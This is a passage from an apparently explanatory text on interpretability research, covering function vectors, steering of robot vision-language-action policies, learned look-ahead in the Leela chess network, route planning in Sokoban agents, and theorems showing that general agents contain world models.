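In these experiments the prompt stated the operation with a plus or minus sign, but a prompt can also show a task through examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a language model will usually continue with "late", though the word "opposite" isn't in the prompt. The model must therefore represent what the examples have in common. Eric Todd and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single direction in a model's activations, which they called a function vector, can carry this information.

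To build a function vector for opposites, we run the model on many prompts like this, save the output of each attention head at the last position, and average it over the prompts. To find which heads matter, we take prompts whose examples pair words at random, patch in one head's average at a time, and keep the few heads whose averages do most to restore the correct answer. The sum of their averages is the function vector. If we add it to a middle layer's activation while the model reads "fast:" with no examples, the model tends to answer "slow".

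The function vector triggers the skill but doesn't contain it. The same list of numbers works for "fast" and for "early", so later layers have to supply the opposite of each word. The vector would do nothing useful if added to a network with different weights. Someone who had only the vector might learn which task the model was performing, but not how the model performs it.

### Robot policies

Motor skills are even harder to put into words. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "place penguin in basket" and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. Many VLAs use some rare words from the original model's vocabulary as codes for movements, and after this training they output only these codes.

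In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) investigated whether ordinary words still have a role inside such a policy. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the activation, and researchers can check which vocabulary words that list favours. In the VLA π0-FAST, one neuron's list favoured "slow" and "slowly" along with several movement codes. Neurons with a recognisable theme were about as common after robot training as before it.

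The researchers then forced groups of these neurons to fire at a fixed strength. In simulations of ten tasks with a VLA called OpenVLA, the gripper moved 28% farther on average with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones, and up to 149% farther in some settings. They also trained π0-FAST on 75 recordings of a physical UR5 arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high level, then ran it on the arm. Every recording had the same instruction, so none linked the word "low" to a low path. Even so, forcing six "low" neurons to fire produced the lowest paths over ten runs, and had more effect than adding "low" to the instruction. The "high" neurons changed little, perhaps because the arm already lifted the toy high.

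A second test on the arm, this time of speed, was also one-sided, with steering working for the "slow" neurons but not the "fast" ones. This evidence is weaker because the researchers compared movements the steered policy would have made, while the arm carried out only the unsteered ones. Three of the six "slow" neurons also favoured "safe" rather than "slow". As with any steering, neither test shows that the policy normally relies on these neurons.

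In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied what such policies rely on, using five VLAs, one policy without language, and more than 420,000 runs. To find features, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept and task combinations, which suggests that several features carry the same concept. They also found that a description can look accurate and still lose the skill. The VLA π0.5 processes 50 movement steps at a time. An autoencoder that averaged over these steps kept more than 95% of the variation in the activations it was trained to reproduce, but when the policy ran on the autoencoder's output, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The average no longer showed whether the arm was approaching an object,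 handling it or finishing.

Their main experiment tested whether the activations that drive the arm encode a task or a path through space. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them, moment by moment, into a run with a different scene and instruction. The arm's movements matched the recorded task 99.6% of the time, over 1,968 runs, compared with 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5, two other VLAs. On a physical UR10e arm, the injected activations made π0.5 perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random edits of the same size did so in 1 of 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 runs and closed on another block or on empty air.

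Grant, Zhao and Wang conclude that the policy runs a motor program tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why VLAs often fail when objects move by a few centimetres. The injection doesn't fully establish this, because it overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer module and so left little computation that could have adapted the movement to the new scene. A policy that located the object by sight and worked out a path to it might well have the same kind of coordinates in its last layers. Without the injection, the arm did reach for the moved object. The experiment therefore shows what the late activations contain, but not how the policy computed them or whether it planned the path the way some networks plan in the puzzle game Sokoban.

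The evidence about instructions is more direct. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene strongly suggested the goal, and from 92.6% to 5.8% where the scene was ambiguous. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, still succeeded 96% of the time without an instruction when the scene strongly suggested the goal. When told *not* to do something, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Yet linear probes on the late layers could distinguish the types of instruction with over 99% accuracy. The information was in the activations but had little influence when the scene made the goal clear. SmolVLA was an exception, failing all 500 runs without an instruction on such tasks.

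Instructions may work somewhat like function vectors. Without an instruction, four of the five VLAs could still choose the intended goal when their activations were edited at the positions where the instruction would normally appear. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not have this effect. The edit selects a movement, which the rest of the policy has to produce.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They replaced words with synonyms or broader terms, reversed directions such as "left", named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then estimated how much each change affected the predicted movement at each layer. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, while reversing a direction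 had the largest effect in the early layers.

The findings for π0.5 are less certain. Wulff and Cangelosi relied mainly on attribution patching, a faster method that estimates a patch's effect from how the error responds to tiny changes. Its estimates correlated with the effects of real patches at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only at 0.089 in π0.5, where the two methods gave opposite results for whether reversing a direction increased or decreased the error. Wulff and Cangelosi also measured every prediction against the original demonstration. If "left plate" becomes "right plate", a policy could depart from that demonstration either because it followed the new instruction or because it made a mistake. The word "left" affects what GR00T N1.7 does, but finding out whether the arm goes to the correct plate would require runs with the changed instruction.

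## Do policies trained only to act also plan?

A robot arm reaching for a toy may be following a path it worked out in advance, or it may be choosing each small movement from the latest camera image, and the two can look the same from the outside. The same question arises in chess. A conventional chess engine plans with hand-written code that plays moves on a copy of the board, tries out the opponent's replies and compares the results. A policy network has no such code and isn't trained to predict what will happen next, but training might still have produced something that serves the same function.

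To test this, we need a definition of planning that doesn't mention code. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. If a network forms plans, a probe should be able to read future actions from its activations. If the plans influence its behaviour, editing them should change what it does now. And if it evaluates its plans, they should change when the situation does, for instance when a wall blocks the planned route.

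### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied its policy network without the search, so that it scored the legal moves in a single pass. A slightly smaller network of this kind has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs. Leela learned to match the results of an earlier version's searches, but the training target covers only the immediate move.

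The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate activation for each of the 64 squares. Attention heads carry information between squares. A move's final score depends only on the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

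Many positions don't require look-ahead, so the researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. They removed every puzzle in which a tiny network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10%. They kept a remaining puzzle only if the 109-million-parameter Leela gave each of the winning side's moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count both sides' moves, so the rook move is the third.

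They then made a corrupted copy of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a piece other than a pawn. A typical position allows a few hundred such changes. They wanted one that affected Leela but not the tiny network, so it had to push Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% while reducing the tiny network's log odds for that move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by no more than 0.2. They also rejected changes that made the position much better, since these often just make a stronger move available. Of the changes that passed, they used the one that altered the tiny network's move probabilities least. An enemy pawn that directly attacks g6 would usually fail this test, because even a weak network can detect the threat.

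Next, they patched activations from the corrupted position into Leela's run on the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far the log odds of the winning move fell. In early layers, the altered square had the largest effect. In late layers, it was the square where the first move lands, since the network computes that move's score there. In between, the square where the *third* move lands became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to turn 50% into 37%. In the example, the score of the knight move would thus depend on information stored at h4, which the rook hasn't reached yet.

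One attention head seems to carry this information back to the first move. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information flows from one square to another. In head 12 of layer 12, the weight from the third move's landing square to the first move's was the largest in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting this weight to zero reduced the winning move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero.

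Other heads may help compute what the third move would lead to. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The rook heads, for example, could pass on which squares a rook would attack after landing on h4. To test this, the researchers took puzzles with lines longer than three moves and cut the flow of information out of the third move's landing square, but only in heads for the piece making that move. They left the link to the piece's starting square intact so the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same flow in heads for other pieces had little effect.

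Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each candidate square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_first) + c,

where h_y is the activation of square y, h_first is the activation of the square where the first move lands, and training sets the tables U and V and the offset c. After layer 12 the probe was right in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

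All the effects were weaker than the averages in the 17% of selected puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In these puzzles, cutting the single attention weight had less effect than cutting the other 4,095. In the remaining 83%, the reply lands on the same square, usually because the first move is a sacrifice and the reply captures the piece. Such puzzles made up 47% of the set before the selection.

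### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, started from this difference and sorted puzzles by where the moves land. In group 112, the first and second moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. In group 123, all three squares differ. Head 12 of layer 12 had its largest effect in group 112, whereas no single head stood out in group 123.

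Cruz also tested the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in group 11223, where the opponent twice captures the piece that has just moved. It had hardly any effect in group 11233, where the fifth move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. Effects for the seventh move were small, and a probe for it did only slightly better than one on a random network. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to fade out after about four moves of its own and three replies.

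The same attention head also carried information back from the fifth move, and slightly from the seventh, if the squares formed the right pattern. This suggests that the mechanism works at several depths, not just for the third move. However, the head matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other lines.

Jenner and colleagues had followed only the best line in each puzzle, but a player who plans usually compares several. Cruz therefore searched about 4 million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. The two lines had to use different squares for their first and third moves, and the best line could not end in checkmate, which left only 609 puzzles. Patching the third-move square of one line often increased the odds of the other line's first move. This suggests that Leela represents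 follow-ups for both lines, but it doesn't reveal a separate step that compares them, because probabilities add up to 1 and anything that makes one first move less likely tends to make the other more likely.

### When look-ahead finds the move and the network plays another

A network could plan correctly and still act on something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this happens in Leela. They used the logit lens, which skips the later layers and sends a layer's activations straight to the part of the network that scores moves, to read a provisional move from each layer. These moves get better with depth. In a tournament, the readout after layer 10 played at a rating of about 1,080, while the complete network reached 2,268.

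In some puzzles, however, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using essentially the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved. The network also has a second output, which estimates each side's chances of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose.

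With so many layers, one of them might favour the right move by luck, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They also cut the one attention weight that carries information from the third move to the first, using forgotten puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, so in those the provisional solution clearly depended on look-ahead. In the others, information about the third move may have reached the first by another route, or simple rules of thumb may have been enough.

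The moves that Leela drops have something in common. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead of the correct one. To measure this preference for caution, Sandmann and colleagues took human-made scores for properties such as king safety from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish. For each layer they computed

Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)],

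where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m and c is the score. Suppose an attacking move lowers king safety by 20 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives them 75% and 25% has a preference of −10, and one that reverses the probabilities has a preference of +10. In Leela, the middle layers favour threats against the opponent, while the late layers put more weight on the safety of Leela's own king.

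The researchers then steered Leela against this caution. The most effective steering, at layer 13, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats and recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered Leela solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions had much less effect. But the steering against caution also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. It seems to make Leela more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles where the winning move is usually a sacrifice. So the recoveries support the idea that caution displaced the correct move, but they don't show that caution was the only cause.

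Leela's training target would have rewarded the sacrifice over the cautious move if the forgotten puzzles had come up in training. The target was the result of a search, not the solution to a puzzle, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on these puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, and in 99.4% of puzzles that move got the most visits. The network probably carries caution over from ordinary games, where it works, to rare positions where it doesn't. In solved puzzles, the final layer makes the engine's search more efficient.

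### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single careless push can make the level unsolvable.

Most of this research uses a network called DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, which Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by trial and error from rewards and is not trained to predict the next board. It is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory from one step to the next. In the version Bush and colleagues studied, the memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates all three layers three times before each move, and each round of updates is called a tick.

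Bush and colleagues used two probes on this memory. For each square, one predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the level ended. The probes did far better when given the agent's memory than when given the board itself. The 32 numbers for a square were enough to make the predictions about it, and adding those of its neighbours helped little.

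If we draw the decoded directions as arrows on the board, they often join up into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. This resembles bidirectional search, in which a program searches for a path from both ends until the two halves meet. In some levels the agent's first route is direct but blocked, which it then replaces with a longer one. In others it reassigns a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also tested levels in which walls appeared or disappeared during play, and give examples of the agent changing its plan. The researchers chose these examples, so we can't infer from them how often the agent does this successfully.

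Extra time improves the agent's plans. When Bush and colleagues forced their agent to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 more ticks, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate. Extra time also improves play. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a DRC network's solve rate rises by 4.7% if it receives the first board ten times before acting. Bush and colleagues also checked their agent every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training, and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

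To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probes' directions to the agent's memory of individual squares. On squares along the short route they added the direction for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the direction that leads into it. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long way and solved the level in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% to 33.7% for random edits of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56.2% to 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 31.5% for random edits. Results differed widely from one random edit to another.

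The edits specified only the start of the long route, and the agent had to fill in the rest. In the levels that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded plan changed to a complete route along the new path. This is better evidence of planning than if the edits had changed only the next step.

### How the weights build a path

Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of this process from the weights of a separately trained DRC network. They found that the plan is visible without probes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. They call 59 of the 96 channels path channels. A high value in a "right" channel, for instance, means the agent will push a box right from that square. When the researchers erased the values these channels carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. The same edit lowered it by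 10.5% when applied to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when applied to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

Reading the channels directly also made edits more reliable. Changing the box channels redirected the agent's next action in 86.3% of attempts, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the channels that track the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

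The network updates its channels with kernels, small tables of weights that compute a square's new value from its neighbours' values. A simplified example shows how they extend a path. Take a row of squares numbered 1 to 5, with a box on 1 and a target on 5. In the "right" channel, the network first activates square 1, where the box starts, and square 4, from which the last push would reach the target. It then applies

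new(x) = old(x) + old(x − 1) + old(x + 1).

Square 2 receives a 1 from square 1, and square 3 receives a 1 from square 4. The two halves now meet, so the channel marks a push to the right from every square between the box and the target. The rule also marks square 5 and the square behind the box. In the real network, negative signals from boxes, targets and walls cancel such extra marks. Other kernels carry a path from one channel into another so that it can turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to go straight for as long as it can.

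The same kernels let the network abandon a planned path that hits a wall. The negative value at the wall spreads back along the path and weakens it, which lets an alternative grow. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced that value to be positive in one level, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit at moments in 512 levels when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value. The edit stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in channels for the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses.

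If two routes for a box are still possible, the channels for different directions suppress one another on the square the routes share until only the strongest stays active. When the researchers removed the kernels responsible, both routes stayed active. The network doesn't seem to compare lengths, but it usually ends up with the shorter route because that one tends to connect first. The researchers showed this by writing two unfinished routes into the memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network thus evaluates routes mainly by removing blocked ones and keeping the one with the strongest activation.

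### Could these be stored patterns?

A sceptic can accept most of these results about chess and still deny that Leela plans. Strong players recognise thousands of tactical motifs, such as a knight sacrifice that opens a line for a rook. If Leela has stored such motifs, recognising one could activate the squares of its follow-up moves. Probes would then find the third move, and patching its square would affect the first, even though the network had never worked out where each move would lead. Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Filtering out positions that the tiny network can solve doesn't rule out pattern matching, because Leela has about 280 times as many parameters in which to store patterns.

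The objection is much weaker for Sokoban. The kernels build routes square by square, using the same local rule everywhere on the board. This fits Davies's test for tacit knowledge, since one mechanism produces many different routes. The mechanism can also work on boards larger than any in training. Taufeeque and colleagues' network was trained on 10 × 10 grids, and on much larger ones its long paths faded before they could connect. After the researchers made the relevant kernels 20% stronger and replaced the output stage, which fits only one board size, the network solved a 40 × 40 level. A route memorised from a 10 × 10 grid would have been too short for that level.

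The network has quirks that a textbook search wouldn't have. Moving the agent by one square can change which plan the network chooses for no apparent reason, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network switches between boxes. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more DRC networks, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run. But DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, which makes it easy to extend a path from square to square. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one other type of network in Sokoban, and in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

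For chess, the best evidence against the sceptic comes from the experiment on attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. It left the third move in place and blocked only information about that move's effects on other squares, yet the first move's score usually fell. A stored motif that only listed its follow-up moves wouldn't depend on this information. The network also uses one attention head at several depths, which suggests something more general than a list of motifs, though a stored pattern for "sacrifice, capture, follow-up" could apply at several depths too. Both findings come mainly from positions with a sacrifice and a forced reply. There is much less evidence for positions where the first three moves all land on different squares, and none of these studies tested for look-ahead in quiet positions.

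## Does a capable policy contain a model of its world?

The networks that plan routes in Sokoban must hold some information about what a push does, or they could not tell a blocked route from an open one. But it isn't obvious that every capable policy needs a world model, meaning information sufficient to predict what follows from an action in a given state. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because a robot that keeps looking and reacting can use the world as "its own best model". A thermostat works this way, keeping a room warm without any information about how fast the room loses heat.

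In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues object that this theorem counts even a policy that takes the same action in every state as a "model". They prove a more informative result about policies that can pursue many different goals. From such a policy's choices, one can work out approximately what each action is likely to do.

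### A theorem about general agents

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A world model here is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities, one for every combination of state, action and next state.

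The agent receives a goal and the current state, and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and then switching on the dishwasher on the next move. A goal can also include several alternative sequences, and completing any one of them counts as success. The number n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. It doesn't measure time, since a single sub-goal, such as reaching the kitchen, may take many moves.

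The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate. If the best policy would achieve some goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem then guarantees that the agent's policy determines estimates with

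|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose δ = 0.1 and an action has a 50% chance of leading to some state. If the agent can handle 51 sub-goals, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.105, and with 201 sub-goals the limit falls to 0.053. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate. With δ = 0.9, which allows the agent to succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, the limit is again 0.105 if the agent can handle 451 sub-goals.

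The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.021, about twice the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. The theorem therefore doesn't require a capable agent to know about a fault that occurs once in a hundred attempts, although a safety inspector may want to ask about just such a fault.

### Reading probabilities off choices

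Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot whose goal is to repair a machine or alert an engineer. Which it should try depends on how likely each is to work, so its choice reveals some information about those probabilities. Their algorithm uses artificial either-or goals to estimate one probability at a time.

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.3, and the door then swings shut again. We let the robot choose between two goals. One is to raise its left arm and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes. The other is to raise its right arm and then open the door more than k times in ten pushes. The arm it raises shows which goal it chose. The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so it should choose the goal with the more likely result.

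For k = 2, the chance of at most two successes is 38%, so a perfect agent bets on more than two. For k = 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it switches to betting on at most three. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives the estimate P̂ = 0.3. This estimate happens to be exact, but an agent facing a door with P = 0.33 would switch at the same point. More pushes would separate the two cases but make the goal longer. Each push adds two sub-goals, one for pushing at the door and one for the outcome, so ten pushes and the arm movement make n = 21.

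An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, the robot may pick the less likely goal as long as its chance is at least half that of the other. It could then switch at 2, 3 or 4, which would give an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. The example also shows why the method misses rare events. If a push works only 1% of the time, the chance of no success in 25 pushes is 78%, so even a perfect agent would choose "at most zero" straight away, and our estimate would be 0.

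To recover the complete world model, we repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. The algorithm needs only the agent's choices, so it works even if the developer keeps the network's weights private. It also avoids training a probe, which might learn part of the answer itself. But it needs an agent that accepts strange goals and pursues them competently. The number of questions also grows quickly with the size of the environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations, and a robot with a camera has far too many possible states to list.

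Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the algorithm on randomly generated environments of that size. This version compares runs of successes with runs of failures. For the door, a perfect agent would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one success, because 0.7³ = 0.34 is more than 0.3. But it would prefer one success to four failures in a row, because 0.7⁴ = 0.24 is less than 0.3. These two choices alone show that P is between 0.28 and 0.32.

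The agents in the test learned from between 500 and 10,000 random moves. All of them failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the algorithm still worked because they did well on average. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. For the most experienced agents, the error stayed near 0.031 once goals were deeper than about 100. We would expect about that much error if the algorithm was recovering the agents' own estimates almost exactly. Ten thousand random moves give roughly 100 observations per state and action, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

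However, these agents built an explicit table of transition probabilities and planned with it. The algorithm didn't have access to the table, so the test shows that one can recover a world model from choices, but not that a network trained only to act would have acquired one. For such networks, the evidence is the theorem, and its guarantee no longer holds if an agent fails completely at even one of the goals the proof relies on.

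Long goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at every goal that must be achieved on its next move without revealing any limit on any single transition probability. If such an agent pushes a door instead of pulling it, we learn only that pushing works at least as well. Pushing might work 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or 2% and 1%. If all actions have the same effect, every choice is optimal and none is informative. The either-or goals reveal more than a ranking of actions because they make the agent weigh different numbers of successes against each other.

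### Random choices, hidden states and a single goal

Three papers from 2026 relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, as many trained policies do. The proof requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot can achieve a rate of one half without knowing anything about the door. If it flips a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", it succeeds half the time, since one of the two must come true. The best possible chance of success is at most 100%, so the robot always achieves at least half of it. Below this threshold, the guarantee still holds but is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, Cifuentes's formula gives an error limit of about 0.19 instead of 0.105.

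Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. Goals with just two alternatives, like one success against four failures in a row, are enough to recover the probabilities.

His guarantee also holds for agents that can't fully observe their state, even if all states look identical to them. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. Our robot could wander at random in the dark and would eventually push the door ten times. It only has to get its first move right, where it bets on the number of successes, and to bet well it must already know how likely a push is to succeed. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same, an agent can then be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

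In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) states the goals in terms of observations. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a given series of actions. One such bet shows only whether the agent should consider the observation more likely than not, so a 60% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same bet. Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to all such bets may not reveal the probabilities. He therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose the true chance of the observation is 72% and we offer ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. A perfect agent bets on the observation over the first seven lotteries and chooses the lottery for the last three, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

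Nayebi also replaces the requirement that the agent do well at every goal with a requirement on its average performance, which is much easier to check. With this change, however, longer goals can no longer make the guarantee as tight as we like. In his formula for fully observed environments, part of the possible error depends only on the average shortfall and stays the same however large n becomes. This makes sense, because an agent with a good average could still know nothing about a few transitions.

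Another of Nayebi's results concerns what an agent must remember. Suppose two corridors look the same but are reached by different routes. The door at the end opens 75% of the time in one and 25% of the time in the other. An agent that keeps no record of its route has to make the same bet in both, so it wins 75% of the time in one corridor and 25% in the other. Its average is 50%, a third below the 75% it could have achieved by betting differently in each. An agent that does better must be in different internal states after the two routes. The theorem therefore applies to the agent's internal state as well as its choices, though it doesn't specify what form the difference takes.

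Even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves some questions about the world unanswered. Suppose a push opens the door 30% of the time and a kick opens it 60% of the time. If a push has just failed, these percentages aren't enough to tell whether a kick would have worked on that occasion, because that depends on whether the same obstacle stops both. Nayebi shows that, in general, the recovered model predicts the effects of actions but usually can't settle what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

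All these results concern agents that accept many goals. Most trained policies have just one, such as winning at chess. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much a policy of this kind reveals. Their agent gets a reward that depends on the state it is in, and its policy maximises the total, the average or a total that gives less weight to later rewards. It sees the current state, has no memory and doesn't randomise. They assume that we start out knowing nothing about the environment, so that all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. Learning the optimal policy then gives us exactly

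S · log₂ A

bits of information about the environment, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

A policy without memory or randomness picks one of A actions in each of S states, so there are A^S possible policies. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, apart from negligibly rare ties. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in A^S, which amounts to S · log₂ A bits of information. This holds for any assignment of rewards to states, as long as the reward isn't the same in every state.

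With 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent probabilities (each of the 100 state-action pairs has 20 possible outcomes, and the last probability follows from the other 19). Specifying them all with any precision would take far more than 46 bits. An agent that is perfect at a single task therefore has to contain some information about its world, but very little compared with a general agent. Real policies may reveal even less, since we usually know something about the environment already. If we know that the brake slows the car, we learn little about cars from a policy that brakes at a red light.

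### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

These theorems derive a model from competence. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead examined what trained networks have learned. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to other tasks. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if such a network has learned how its domain works, this should affect what it infers from a small amount of new data. They call their test an inductive bias probe, but it doesn't read activations as the probes described earlier do.

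One of their test cases is a walker on a line of five positions. The network is trained on sequences of moves (right, left or stay) that always start at position 1, and it learns to predict which move may come next. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. We give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the network on a few labelled sequences, and use the copy to label new ones. There is no single correct answer for a position whose label wasn't in the fine-tuning data, so we check the copy's labels against each other. Over many rounds with new random labels and fresh copies, sequences that end at the same position should get the same label, and sequences that end at different positions should often get different ones. A network that gave every sequence the same label would pass the first check but fail the second.

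In the five-position task, every network always predicted a legal next move, but the networks' scores on the probe varied widely. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step, scored 0.78 out of 1 for treating equal states alike and 0.92 for telling different states apart. A transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68.

Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to Othello, where the state is the board. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, while a copy that had never trained on Othello games scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained copy 0.84. A network can score well on this second measure if its predictions vary with irrelevant details of the sequence, so the higher score doesn't mean that the untrained copy knew more about Othello. But the trained network clearly didn't tend to rely on the board when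 learning new tasks.

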